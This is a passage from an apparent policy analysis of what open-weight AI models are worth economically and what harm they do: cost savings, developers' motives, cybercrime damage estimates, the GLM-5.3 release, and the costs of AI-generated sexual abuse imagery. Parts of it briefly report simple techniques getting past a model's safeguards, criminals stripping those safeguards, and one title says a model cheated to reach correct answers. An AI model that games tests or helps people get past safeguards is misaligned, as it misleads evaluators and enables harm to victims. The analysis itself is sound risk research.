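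Open models had a much smaller share in surveys of large companies. Menlo surveyed 495 US business decision-makers in November 2025 and found that open models accounted for 11% of their AI use, down from 19% a year earlier. Chinese open models accounted for 1%. Within weeks of that survey, open models' share on OpenRouter was 31%. Large companies' use may have shifted in 2026 too, but OpenRouter's figures cannot establish that it did.

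Counting tokens also gives a lot of weight to agents, which reread their earlier work at every step. The average agent request in October 2026 contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. A few popular models can therefore noticeably change the total. In the week that Yicai Global described, one DeepSeek model handled 31% of all tokens on the platform.

The estimate of missed savings could be too low or too high. Nagle and Yue argue that if even OpenRouter's adventurous customers overlook cheaper models, other customers must overlook more, which would make the estimate too low. But the companies most determined to save money may already be doing so by running open models on their own machines. The data do not include that use, which could make the estimate too high.

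### Why companies give models away

An analyst who expects open models to bring benefits for years must assume that someone will keep paying to train them. The price of using an open model covers the computing power to run it but not its training, and the developer receives nothing when other companies host it. Nagle and Yue do not settle why developers still release open models.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, try to infer developers' motives from their behavior. They studied 95 open models released between 2023 and 2025 by Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. They scored each model's openness on six features, including its license and how much its developer disclosed about the training data. They measured adoption by counting how many developers built on each model on Hugging Face.

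Jamison and Yu found that models attracted more developers when they were more open, but the effect shrank as model quality rose. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the effect turned negative above about 0.43, and the best model in the data scored 0.575. They suggest that openness helps the best models less because few people can afford to run them. They also found that an extra 100 developers building on a model was associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the quality of its successor, perhaps because the owner learns from their work. Nagle and Yue's estimates leave out this kind of benefit and all the value of fine-tuning, and Nagle and Yue think these omissions could be worth more than what they measured.

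Jamison and Yu then assumed that each company chooses the most profitable degree of openness. At that level, the cost of being slightly more open must equal the immediate gain plus the future gain. They estimate that the immediate gain covers less than half the cost and attribute the remaining gain to better future models and a larger following. Of the four major developers they examined separately, they found a clear immediate gain only for Qwen.

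The idea is plausible, but this split between present and future is weak evidence for it. Nobody observes the cost of openness directly, so Jamison and Yu chose costs that would make the companies' actual decisions look sensible. In this first step, they set the immediate value of each adopter at 2.5, in the model's own units. In the second step, they used those costs to estimate the same value and got 0.03. They considered repeating the two steps until the two values agreed, but found the procedure unstable.

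Jamison and Yu also measure the value of openness to the company that publishes the model, which may differ from its value to everyone else. Their work matters to a cost-benefit tally mainly because companies that publish for strategic reasons can stop when their strategy changes. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026.

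### When more openness makes people worse off

Openness can also change what developers charge, and in theory this can leave people worse off overall. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how, using a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, an established developer sets a license fee and decides how much technical information and how many tools to publish. Another company pays the fee and adapts the developer's AI model to build a product. In the second period, a rival developer arrives, and the company can switch to the rival's model.

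Publishing more makes an established developer's model easier to adapt, but some of what the developer publishes also makes a rival's model easier to adopt. A company that builds a product on the established developer's model gains experience with it, which gives the company a reason to stay. When this experience matters a lot, the developer does best by charging a low fee at first, because the company then invests more in its product, learns more about the model, and remains a paying customer.

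If a government requires full openness, switching may become so easy that the developer can no longer keep its customer. The developer then has no reason to charge a low fee and raises it, and the customer may invest less in its product even though the model is easier to adapt. In an invented example, this costs society $8 million in the first period and easier switching brings $5 million in benefits in the second, so the rule causes a net loss of $3 million. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap".

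Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. When a government pays part of the cost of using a model, the developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less. Society can then be worse off even before counting the government's spending. Under other conditions, a small subsidy benefits both developers, the company and its customers.

Xu and colleagues show that these losses are possible but don't show that they are common. The trap can disappear in a version of their model where the company can take its experience to the rival. Their argument is also about a developer that is required to be open and can still charge a license fee after publishing everything. It applies less well to a developer that chooses to publish weights under a free license, which has no fee to raise but might raise the prices of its hosting services or closed models. An analyst who holds those prices fixed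 could get even the sign of the benefit wrong.

### Other estimates of the benefits

*The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI* (Hermansen and Osborne, 2025) is a Linux Foundation report commissioned by Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open models. It gathers existing research and surveys on adoption, costs and jobs. It is a useful guide to why organizations choose open models, but it does not provide an independent dollar estimate of what those models are worth.

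Nagle and Yue cite a 2025 survey-based estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that chatbots such as ChatGPT generate $97 billion in consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. Probably only a small part of this depends on open weights, because the leading chatbots run on closed models and many people use them for free.

Multiplying the $97 billion by open models' share of chatbot use would still overstate their contribution, because most of their users could switch to a closed chatbot. Suppose 10% of the surplus comes from apps that run on open models, and that their users would keep 80% of the value if they had to switch. Openness would then account for 2% of the total, or about $1.9 billion. The 10% and 80% are invented, but an analyst would need real values for both to credit any of the surplus to openness. The analyst would also need to avoid adding the result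 to savings that already include the same users.

### Benefits that are hard to price

Privacy is probably the easiest of the remaining benefits to value. A hospital might run an open model to keep patient records in-house. If it could buy a private version of a closed model instead, the extra price is an upper bound on what it would lose without the open model. If the law or the hospital's own rules forbid even that, it would lose the full value of the work the model does, minus the cost of running it.

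Resilience is the ability to keep working when a provider fails, raises its prices or cuts off a customer. An analyst could estimate its value like expected damage. Suppose a company loses $1 million for each day without AI and faces a 2% chance each year of a five-day interruption. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year. A downloaded model that gets the company running again after one day reduces this to $20,000, so the backup is worth $80,000 a year before maintenance costs. The probability of an interruption is the difficult input to estimate, especially for rare events such as a government ordering a provider to stop serving foreign customers.

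Independent research is harder to value. Outside researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally or to repeat an experiment on a version that will not change. Counting what they spend measures their effort rather than the usefulness of their work, and valuing software by what it cost to write has the same weakness. Counting the models that people build from a published one has a similar limitation, because the total includes abandoned models as well as useful ones. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 models based on Qwen alone. Some people also count safety research as a reduction in the risk of an AI takeover, but that reduction belongs on the harm side of a tally.

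If open models prevent a few companies from controlling AI, the benefits would be both economic and political. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organizations argued in a public letter that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid dependence on one supplier. The economic benefits include lower prices and easier switching, which an analyst should not count again if they have already been estimated. The remaining benefit is a wider spread of political and commercial power, and market prices do not reveal its value.

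Governments may disagree about whether a shift in power is a benefit. Nagle told Eastwood that countries with little money to spend will turn to open models, and that American influence may decline if those models come only from China. African governments could therefore count a Chinese release that saves their users money as a gain, while the US government counts it as a loss.

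## Estimating damage from fraud and cybercrime

Fraud and cybercrime are the easiest misuses of open-weight models to express in dollars, because criminals already steal large sums and many victims can say what they lost. Estimating the added damage requires knowing what these crimes cost now and how much a model would raise that cost. Researchers know the current cost to within about a factor of ten. The most detailed published calculation of the increase is based largely on its authors' judgment.

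### What cybercrime costs already

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates and puts the damage at about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper was written for GovAI, a nonprofit research group, as a baseline for judging what AI adds. It counts both attacks on computers and online fraud, because fraudsters often rely on data that hackers have stolen.

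| Part of the total | $ billion a year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money that individuals lose | 200 | Survey of about 10,000 American adults in 2020 |
| Losses and repair costs of businesses and institutions | 200 | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses in 2025 |
| Spending on prevention | 100 | Market researchers' figures for security spending |

The business estimate starts from the UK survey, in which 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year. Of those, 16% had suffered some harm, and the worst incident had cost the harmed businesses £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures and converting to dollars gives about $726 per business. Lukosiute and colleagues then multiply by three to allow for other incidents, by 1.4 million UK businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the UK economy to the world's. The result is about $176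 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge that their factor of three is a guess. Businesses that noticed any attacks had about 20 a year on average, most of them probably harmless. Counting only each business's worst incident would give a world total of about $59 billion, while treating all 20 as equally costly would give $1.2 trillion. They think the truth is closer to the low end because a few bad incidents probably cause most of the damage. The survey had cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, so the average could depend on whether one giant company was among them.

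For individuals, the American survey implies an average loss of about $49 per adult from six kinds of crime. Bank and card fraud accounts for 78% of that, although only about 1% of adults lost money to it. Lukosiute and colleagues adjust the average for inflation, divide it by the six kinds' share of all cybercrime against individuals, and scale it up to the world. With a share of 30%, this gives about $207 billion. But the same table in their report lists the 2024 share as 14%, because investment and cryptocurrency fraud have grown so much since the survey. Using 14% would give about $444 billion for individuals and bring the overall total to nearly $750 billion.

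The estimate for prevention is based on the midpoint of three market researchers' figures, about $200 billion. It assumes that half of this pays for cleaning up after attacks, a cost the business figure already includes.

The $500 billion figure excludes lost sales, stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations, harm to national security, and victims' distress. It also excludes the suffering of the people, at least 370,000 by the count Lukosiute and colleagues use, whom criminal gangs force to work in scam compounds. AI could reduce that harm if gangs replace captive workers with software, or increase it if each captive becomes more profitable.

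Much of the $500 billion is a transfer from victims to criminals. An analyst who counts this transfer as damage is making a moral judgment, which most people would share, that a thief's gain should not count as a benefit to society. Repair costs, about $125 billion of the business figure, are a loss with or without that judgment because they use up labor and equipment.

### Why published totals differ so much

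The security company eSentire put the cost of cybercrime at $9.5 trillion for 2024 without publishing a method. That is 19 times the estimate of Lukosiute and colleagues. Companies that sell protection gain publicity from large figures, but a nonprofit research organization, the RAND Corporation, has also produced totals of this size. In 2018 it published three models that gave $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion.

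RAND's $10.1 trillion figure estimates how much companies could lose if attackers reached all company assets. It doesn't account for how likely an attack is, and RAND acknowledged that it would count even a cornfield among those assets. The $22.5 trillion figure, about 22% of world output, is based on about 900 recorded incidents. RAND calculated the share of revenue that each victim lost and applied it to whole industries, as if every company had suffered an incident bad enough to enter the database. RAND meant both figures as measures of exposure, so quoting them as yearly losses is a misreading.

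Official counts are far lower because they include only what victims report. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, from nearly 860,000 complaints. Most came from the United States, and the total mainly covers money that victims paid or had stolen, with little of what they spent on repairs. A former head of the center estimated that only 10% to 12% of victims complain. Lukosiute and colleagues show what happens if one scales the FBI's figure up:

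**$16.6 billion × 10 for unreported crime × 3.8 for the rest of the world ≈ $631 billion**

If victims reported 90% of losses to the FBI instead of 10%, the estimate would be about $70 billion. The factor of ten is probably too high, because people are more likely to report large losses than small ones.

More recent American figures suggest that losses are growing. In 2025, Americans reported a record $15.9 billion in losses to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 25% more than in 2024, according to *‘What a fool I was’*, an investigation by Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026) for the Associated Press and the television program FRONTLINE. The investigation also cites the FTC's estimate that actual losses in 2024 were close to $200 billion, which is as much for one country as Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for individuals worldwide. The definitions may differ, since the FTC's figure may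 include offline scams, but the comparison is another reason to think that the worldwide estimate could be too low. An official at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, told Mendoza and colleagues that the government has neither an overall estimate of scam losses nor a common definition of a scam.

### Why an AI-driven rise would be hard to see

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20% rise adds $100 billion, a 2% rise adds $10 billion, and a 0.2% rise adds $1 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues chose these amounts because AI companies and legislators have used similar ones to define severe harm. OpenAI's safety framework refers to hundreds of billions of dollars, and a California law, SB 53, uses $1 billion. OpenAI and the California legislature had large single disasters in mind, whereas the damage from fraud is the sum of millions of small thefts.

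Nobody could detect any of these increases directly from the available data. The confidence interval for the current total is $900 billion wide, nine times the largest increase. Repeating the same survey every year would help, because many of its errors would stay constant and cancel out when years are compared. Even then, researchers would have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed. Mendoza and colleagues attribute the growth in scams to both AI and cryptocurrency, and the 25% jump in losses reported to the FTC could also mean that more victims came forward.

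Victims' complaints are poor evidence of whether AI was used, because someone who has lost money to a convincing message rarely knows whether a model wrote it, let alone whether that model's weights were public. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in how many people fraud operations employ. A standing panel of experts would then use these signs to estimate the increase for each type of crime.

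### From the baseline to one model's added damage

Anterola and colleagues estimate the damage from a particular model by first dividing the $500 billion baseline among ten kinds of crime, from mass phishing to attacks on a country's critical systems. They then estimate how many attempts of each kind AI would add and how often those would succeed.

Their example is a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of vetted defenders in April 2026. The phishing row works as follows. Without AI, criminals make 80 million attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and 12% of these succeed:

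**16 million attempts × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year**

The same steps for the other kinds of crime give the table below.

| Kind of crime | Added attempts a year | Success rate of added attempts | Loss per success | Added damage, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | 19.2 |
| Common malicious software | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | 7.2 |
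| Deceiving companies into making payments | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | 15.0 |
| Ransomware against small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | 8.25 |
| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | 12.0 |
| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | 6.0 |
| Four kinds of elite attack | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| Total | | | | 67.9 |

The $67.9 billion is the yearly damage if a company sells the model as a public service. Anterola and colleagues apply exposure multipliers to estimate the damage under other forms of release. Open weights have a multiplier of 2, which gives $135.8 billion. For vetted access, the multiplier ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for governments, which can pose as legitimate customers. The total for vetted access is $0.32 billion.

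Few of these inputs are measurements. Anterola and colleagues say they chose the baseline attempts, success rates and losses so that the ten rows would add up to $500 billion. The phishing row could be half as large if another row were larger by the same amount. They advise against using the values to decide on a release without checking them independently. They also don't calculate how uncertainty in the inputs affects the total, so the $67.9 billion estimate has no proper uncertainty range. It changes in proportion to the baseline, from $13.6 billion at $100 billion to $135.8 billion at $1 trillion.

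The $500 billion baseline fits the calculation imperfectly. A fifth of it is spending on prevention, but Anterola and colleagues spread the entire amount over successful attacks. Leaving prevention out would reduce the $67.9 billion estimate to about $54 billion. They also treat the $500 billion as the cost in a world without AI, although part of it comes from a 2025 survey, when criminals already had chatbots.

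Only the 60% success rate against large firms comes from tests of AI models. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an intrusion in six of 10 trials on a simulated company network. An earlier round of testing produced three completions in ten. These simulated results are weak evidence of how often criminals would succeed against real companies. Elsewhere in the paper, Anterola and colleagues estimate the same probability at 8.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each stage. They do not reconcile the two estimates. Using 8.4% would lower the damage from attacks on large firms from $18 billion to $2.5 billion, and the total to about $52 billion.

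### Existing attempts and older models

The $67.9 billion counts only the attempts that AI adds. But criminals who already send phishing messages can use AI too, and their success rate might also rise from 10% to 12%. The difference equation that Anterola and colleagues give earlier in the paper would include this gain. For phishing, it compares all attempts with AI against all attempts without it:

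**(96 million × 0.12 × $10,000) − (80 million × 0.10 × $10,000) = $35.2 billion**

The extra $16 billion comes from the 80 million attempts that criminals would have made anyway. Counting such attempts in the next five rows of the table as well raises the total from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion. This is the other extreme, since it assumes that every existing criminal adopts the model and benefits as much as the newcomers. If half of them did, the total would be about $116 billion. The choice between the two formulas therefore affects the total more than the choice between a public service and open weights.

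Another problem is how much of the damage to attribute to the model itself. If a model can never complete the simulated intrusion, Anterola and colleagues set its contribution to attacks on large firms at zero, but their total is still $49.9 billion. Almost all of this comes from phishing and other common crimes, which depend little on the ability that makes Mythos Preview unusual. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed none of its ten trials, so it would receive the same $49.9 billion estimate.

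Open models had reached about the same level by June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the Chinese open-weight model had cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. With the multiplier of 2, such a model would cause $99.8 billion in damage a year. A new open model as capable as Mythos Preview would then add only the difference, about $36 billion, instead of the full $135.8 billion.

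The table below applies the numbers from Anterola and colleagues to several comparison cases. The last two rows are an extension of their method.

| Comparison case | Damage in that case, $ billion a year | Damage the open release adds, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 135.8 |
| Service for vetted customers | 0.3 | 135.5 |
| Public service with strong safety filters | 39.3 | 96.5 |
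| Ordinary public service | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Open model like GLM-5.2 already available | 99.8 | 36.0 |
| Equal open model already available | 135.8 | about 0 |

Anyone who quotes $135.8 billion as the cost of opening a model therefore assumes that criminals would otherwise have little or no AI, which was no longer true in 2026.

Anterola and colleagues put most weight on the modest conclusion that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of damage a year, which holds for any baseline between $100 billion and $1 trillion. This threshold is very low, since a 0.2% rise in a $500 billion baseline would reach it. They take the $1 billion figure from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, and acknowledge that a yearly total of small thefts is a different quantity.

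### The multiplier for open weights

Anterola and colleagues multiply $67.9 billion by 2 to get $135.8 billion, but cite no source for that multiplier. They call their multipliers "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting assumptions. Changing the multiplier by 0.1 changes the estimate by $6.8 billion a year.

The multiplier is probably above 1, since criminals can strip an open model's safeguards and use it unmonitored. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals value such models mainly for their privacy. In Saxe's view, no single difficult task holds most criminals back, so they would gain more from an unmonitored assistant that helps with everything than from a more capable one that a provider can cut off.

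It is less clear why the multiplier should be the same for every crime. For phishing, a value of 2 means open weights lead to 32 million added attempts instead of 16 million. But a fraudulent email often looks much like an ordinary business email, so a provider's filters may not stop many people from writing one, and removing them may change little. Filters should matter more for intrusions, where the requests look more suspicious. If the multiplier were 1 for the common crimes in the first four rows and 2 for everything else, the open-weight total would be about $86 billion. Opening the model would then add $18 billion to the damage from a public service, rather than $68 billion.

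The multiplier could also be much higher than 2 for some crimes. Anterola and colleagues suggest breaking it down into who can get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how many attempts they can make, and how often they escape detection. Researchers could partly measure these factors by testing how easily people get past identity checks and safety filters. Nobody has yet combined such measurements into a multiplier for open weights.

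### Defenders use the same models

A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them. Anterola and colleagues leave this benefit out of the $67.9 billion, so that figure is an estimate of gross harm. To see how much the omission might matter, they reduce the damage from the four common crimes, which make up 73% of the total, by 25%, 50% and 75%. They think companies' AI defenses are most advanced against these crimes, but they cite no measurements for this.

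| Reduction in common crimes | Public service, $ billion a year | Open weights at a multiplier of 2, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| 25% | 55.5 | 111.0 |
| 50% | 43.1 | 86.2 |
| 75% | 30.7 | 61.3 |

The figures in the open-weight column are double those in the other column because the multiplier is two. Even if defenders prevented all the added common crime, $18.25 billion in damage would remain for the public service, nearly all of it from attacks on large firms. The total would come near $1 billion only if defenders also reduced the damage from those attacks.

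For a release decision, the reduction should include only the defenses that exist because of the release. A bank that already filters fraud with a closed model would do so without the release. The defenses might also mostly help organizations that are already well protected. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that hospitals, small firms and poorer countries may gain little from AI defenses while facing more attacks. Total damage could then rise even as average defenses improve. An analyst who has already counted safer software as a benefit of the release cannot also subtract it from the harm.

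According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued when it launched GLM-5.3 that openness helps defenders, because small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools that a few closed companies would otherwise control. But vetted access can provide some of the same benefit. Anthropic says the defenders it gave Mythos Preview to found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The defensive benefit of openness is therefore limited to what people outside such programs would have the time and staff to fix with the model.

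### What happened after GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a real test of these estimates. Z.ai announced the model in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on September 29, argues that attackers now have an open model with abilities close to those of Mythos Preview, about five months after Anthropic announced that model.

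Two findings support the argument. In one test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Simple techniques also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated cases, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a rival closed model, so it gains if customers and governments distrust open ones. But others have also rated GLM-5.3 highly. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment that ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the security firm Irregular found that it could complete multi-stage attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

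These tests show what the model can do and how little its safeguards prevent, but damage also depends on how many criminals use the model, what they would have used otherwise, and how well their targets defend themselves. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". They also say that defenders can benefit, but they do not estimate either effect in dollars.

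The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after the weights came out. Blanco reports that Lambert considers this a weakness in the case for banning open models. The lack of a publicly attributed attack is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence against the damage that Anterola and colleagues describe, because most of their total comes from small frauds that would never make the news.

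Investigators could check one implication of their figures for large firms. With open weights, about 9,000 more attacks would succeed each year, or 750 a month, on top of a baseline of roughly 3,100 a month. If criminals had fully adopted GLM-5.3 in September, the companies that investigate breaches should have seen about a quarter more work. A smaller increase would be consistent with slow adoption, and victims often discover an intrusion long after it began. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a Chinese government campaign that kept access to some networks for up to five years.

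Other reports from 2026 show that criminals are interested in open models, but not how much damage they have done with them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described research by the security company Dream, which found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. An open-source agent is a program that directs a model, which may itself be closed, so this case does not establish that open weights played a part.

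The best-documented misuse involves closed models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how spies, extortionists and fraudsters used Claude in operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group ran a network of fake dating apps. Another stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. Some criminals got past access controls by using accounts belonging to companies they had already robbed. Such cases support the assumption that a closed model offered to the public also causes damage.

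These reports can't establish whether criminals prefer closed models, because Anthropic can examine how people use Claude but no company can examine what people do with a model on their own computers. Anthropic also selected these cases as notable and says they are not typical. Police and breach investigators could provide better evidence by recording which model a criminal used whenever they recover the criminal's files. With enough cases, researchers could estimate the share of AI-assisted crime that depends on open weights, and then ask how much of it would have moved to a closed service without open models.

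## Putting a cost on sexual abuse imagery

Sexual abuse imagery is the hardest harm from open-weight models to value in dollars, although its link to open models is among the best documented. Unlike a fraud victim, a girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude image of her has usually lost no money, but the image damages her dignity, safety and mental health. The two main kinds of sexual abuse imagery that AI tools produce are child sexual abuse imagery and sexual images of real adults who did not consent.

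### How much imagery investigators find

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds child sexual abuse imagery and works to get it removed, has its analysts check each item against UK law. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. That was 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), but the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. In the first half of 2026, IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images, 40% more than in all of 2025, as bdnews24 reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That increase is for images only, so the 6,310 isn't comparable with the 2025 total of 8,029, which includes videos.

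IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the organization's totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Much of the material stays on private devices and encrypted networks. The totals also count files rather than children. Some creators make large sets of images of the same child, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, so nobody can convert 8,029 files into a number of victims.

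The largest published figures come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and those contained nothing investigators could act on. NCMEC later restated the 2025 total as more than 400,000, which is about 2% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds in its *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

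The 400,000 figure counts reports, not AI-generated images. Only about 7,000 of the reports fall into NCMEC's category for users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse imagery. About 12,000 concerned abuse imagery that companies had found in training data. For about half of the reports, NCMEC could not tell how the person had used AI.

Counts of victims are much smaller. NCMEC says investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse imagery in 2024 and 2025. In the United Kingdom, a service called Report Remove helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down. It received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing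 software.

### Evidence on open image models

The best measurement of which models people use comes from a study of non-consensual sexual imagery, not child abuse imagery. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected 24,105 non-consensual sexual images and videos from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. Of these, 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities. The study then used a commercial detector that estimates which model made a file.

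Stable Diffusion models accounted for 42.4% of the fully generated images, and Flux for 15.3%. Among videos, Wan accounted for 66.5% and Hunyuan for 7.3%. Developers have published weights for all four families, which together produced about 64% of the files that Cui and colleagues tried to attribute. The true share from open models could be higher, since some of the remaining files may come from other open models, or lower, since some versions of these four are available as paid services and it isn't possible to tell from the family name where a copy was running. The 64% excludes edited photographs, for which the detector was unreliable.

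Cui and colleagues also show that deletion achieves little. In an archive of sexual variants of open models, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), an earlier study of Hugging Face and a similar site, Civitai, found many variants whose descriptions suggested a sexual purpose, although both sites prohibit non-consensual sexual images.

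IWF calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders" making child abuse imagery. Its analysts have seen dark-web forums warn members against using cloud services, which might identify them, and some forums ban anyone who tries. This is good evidence of what those communities prefer, but IWF does not publish the share of images made with open models. NCMEC's reports don't show it either, because companies can report only what happens on their own services.

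The timing of abuse also suggests that new open models may add harm. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how communities devoted to non-consensual images formed within months of Stable Diffusion's release in 2022. IWF's count of abuse videos jumped in 2025, when developers released several open video models. IWF's analysts think those models may have contributed, but IWF does not record which model made each video. Offenders had open image models for years before the jump, so if the analysts are right, it weakens the argument that a new open model adds no harm because offenders already have older ones.

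### Closed services produce it too

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI let users of the social network X edit photographs with its chatbot Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok then generated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is nearly three times IWF's count for all of 2025, although "sexualized" covers many images that would not meet IWF's legal test. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026.

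Grok kept producing non-consensual sexual images of real people after the scandal. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026. Of the about 50,000 conversations in which Grok generated an image, roughly 3% produced such an image. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets. Grok's replies appear publicly on X, so the service distributed each image as soon as it made it.

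The exposure multiplier for open weights could therefore be below 1 for some of this harm. A closed service with weak safeguards and millions of users may harm more people than a downloadable model that takes some skill to run. The multiplier is probably far above 1 for the offenders IWF describes, who avoid cloud services because they fear being traced. A company can fix a closed service, but Fontana and colleagues found abuse throughout the five weeks they studied.

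### What the injury to one victim costs

Researchers have estimated the cost of child sexual abuse in general, so an analyst can use their cost per victim. The most detailed American estimate is in *The economic burden of child sexual abuse in the United States* (Letourneau, Brown and colleagues, 2018). It is based on the 40,387 new nonfatal cases that child protection agencies confirmed in 2015, and puts the extra lifetime costs at $282,734 for each girl abused, in 2015 dollars.

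| Part of the cost for a girl | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost earnings | $223,581 |
| Medical care in childhood | $14,357 |
| Medical care in adulthood | $9,882 |
| Child welfare services | $8,333 |
| Special education | $3,760 |
| Crimes that victims later commit | $2,434 |
| Suicide (the remainder) | about $20,400 |

Lost earnings make up 79% of the total for girls. This estimate is based on a finding that women who were abused as children earn 20.3% less than other women. The same research found no statistically significant effect on men's earnings, so Letourneau and colleagues left lost earnings out of the total for boys, which is only $74,691. They called that figure "artificially low", according to Giles and Alison's *Prioritizing Indecent Image Offenders*.

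The loss of quality of life, which comes closest to measuring the suffering, adds only $41,001 for a girl and $38,904 for a boy. Letourneau and colleagues report it separately because experts disagree about whether to convert it into money. This method assigns a much lower cost to a woman's abuse if she keeps her job than if she loses it, even if she suffers just as badly.

British estimates are also mostly about physical abuse. A Home Office study put the cost of contact abuse at £10.1 billion. Giles, Alison and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the economic burden attributable to online only child sexual abuse offenders*, adapted that estimate to abuse that stays online, such as grooming and sexual blackmail. They removed the costs of rape and physical injury but kept those of emotional harm, lost work and police time. Their total is £7.4 million if they count only offenses the police recorded,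 £59.6 million if they allow for undetected ones, and £1.4 billion if they use surveys of how many adults solicit minors. Dividing each total by its assumed number of victims gives £42,000 to £46,000 per victim, so nearly all of the 190-fold difference between the lowest and highest totals comes from uncertainty about the number of victims.

Giles and colleagues found two studies that compared online and offline abuse. Neither found that online abuse did less psychological damage, but both were small, and neither involved AI-generated images. The closest evidence on images is a 2017 Canadian survey, cited by IWF, of survivors whose abuse had been recorded. Nearly 70% constantly feared being recognized by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had happened. The circulation of an image can therefore cause harm of its own, but some of the survivors' distress comes from physical abuse,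 which victims of fake images have not necessarily suffered.

The Home Office has also published per-crime costs of £39,360 for rape and £6,520 for other sexual offenses, in 2015/16 prices. *An Economic Evaluation of the Impact of Using Rapport-Based Interviewing Approaches* uses these as costs per incident, alongside Letourneau and colleagues' lifetime costs. Applying the £6,520 to each image would be a mistake, because one offender can make hundreds of images of one child.

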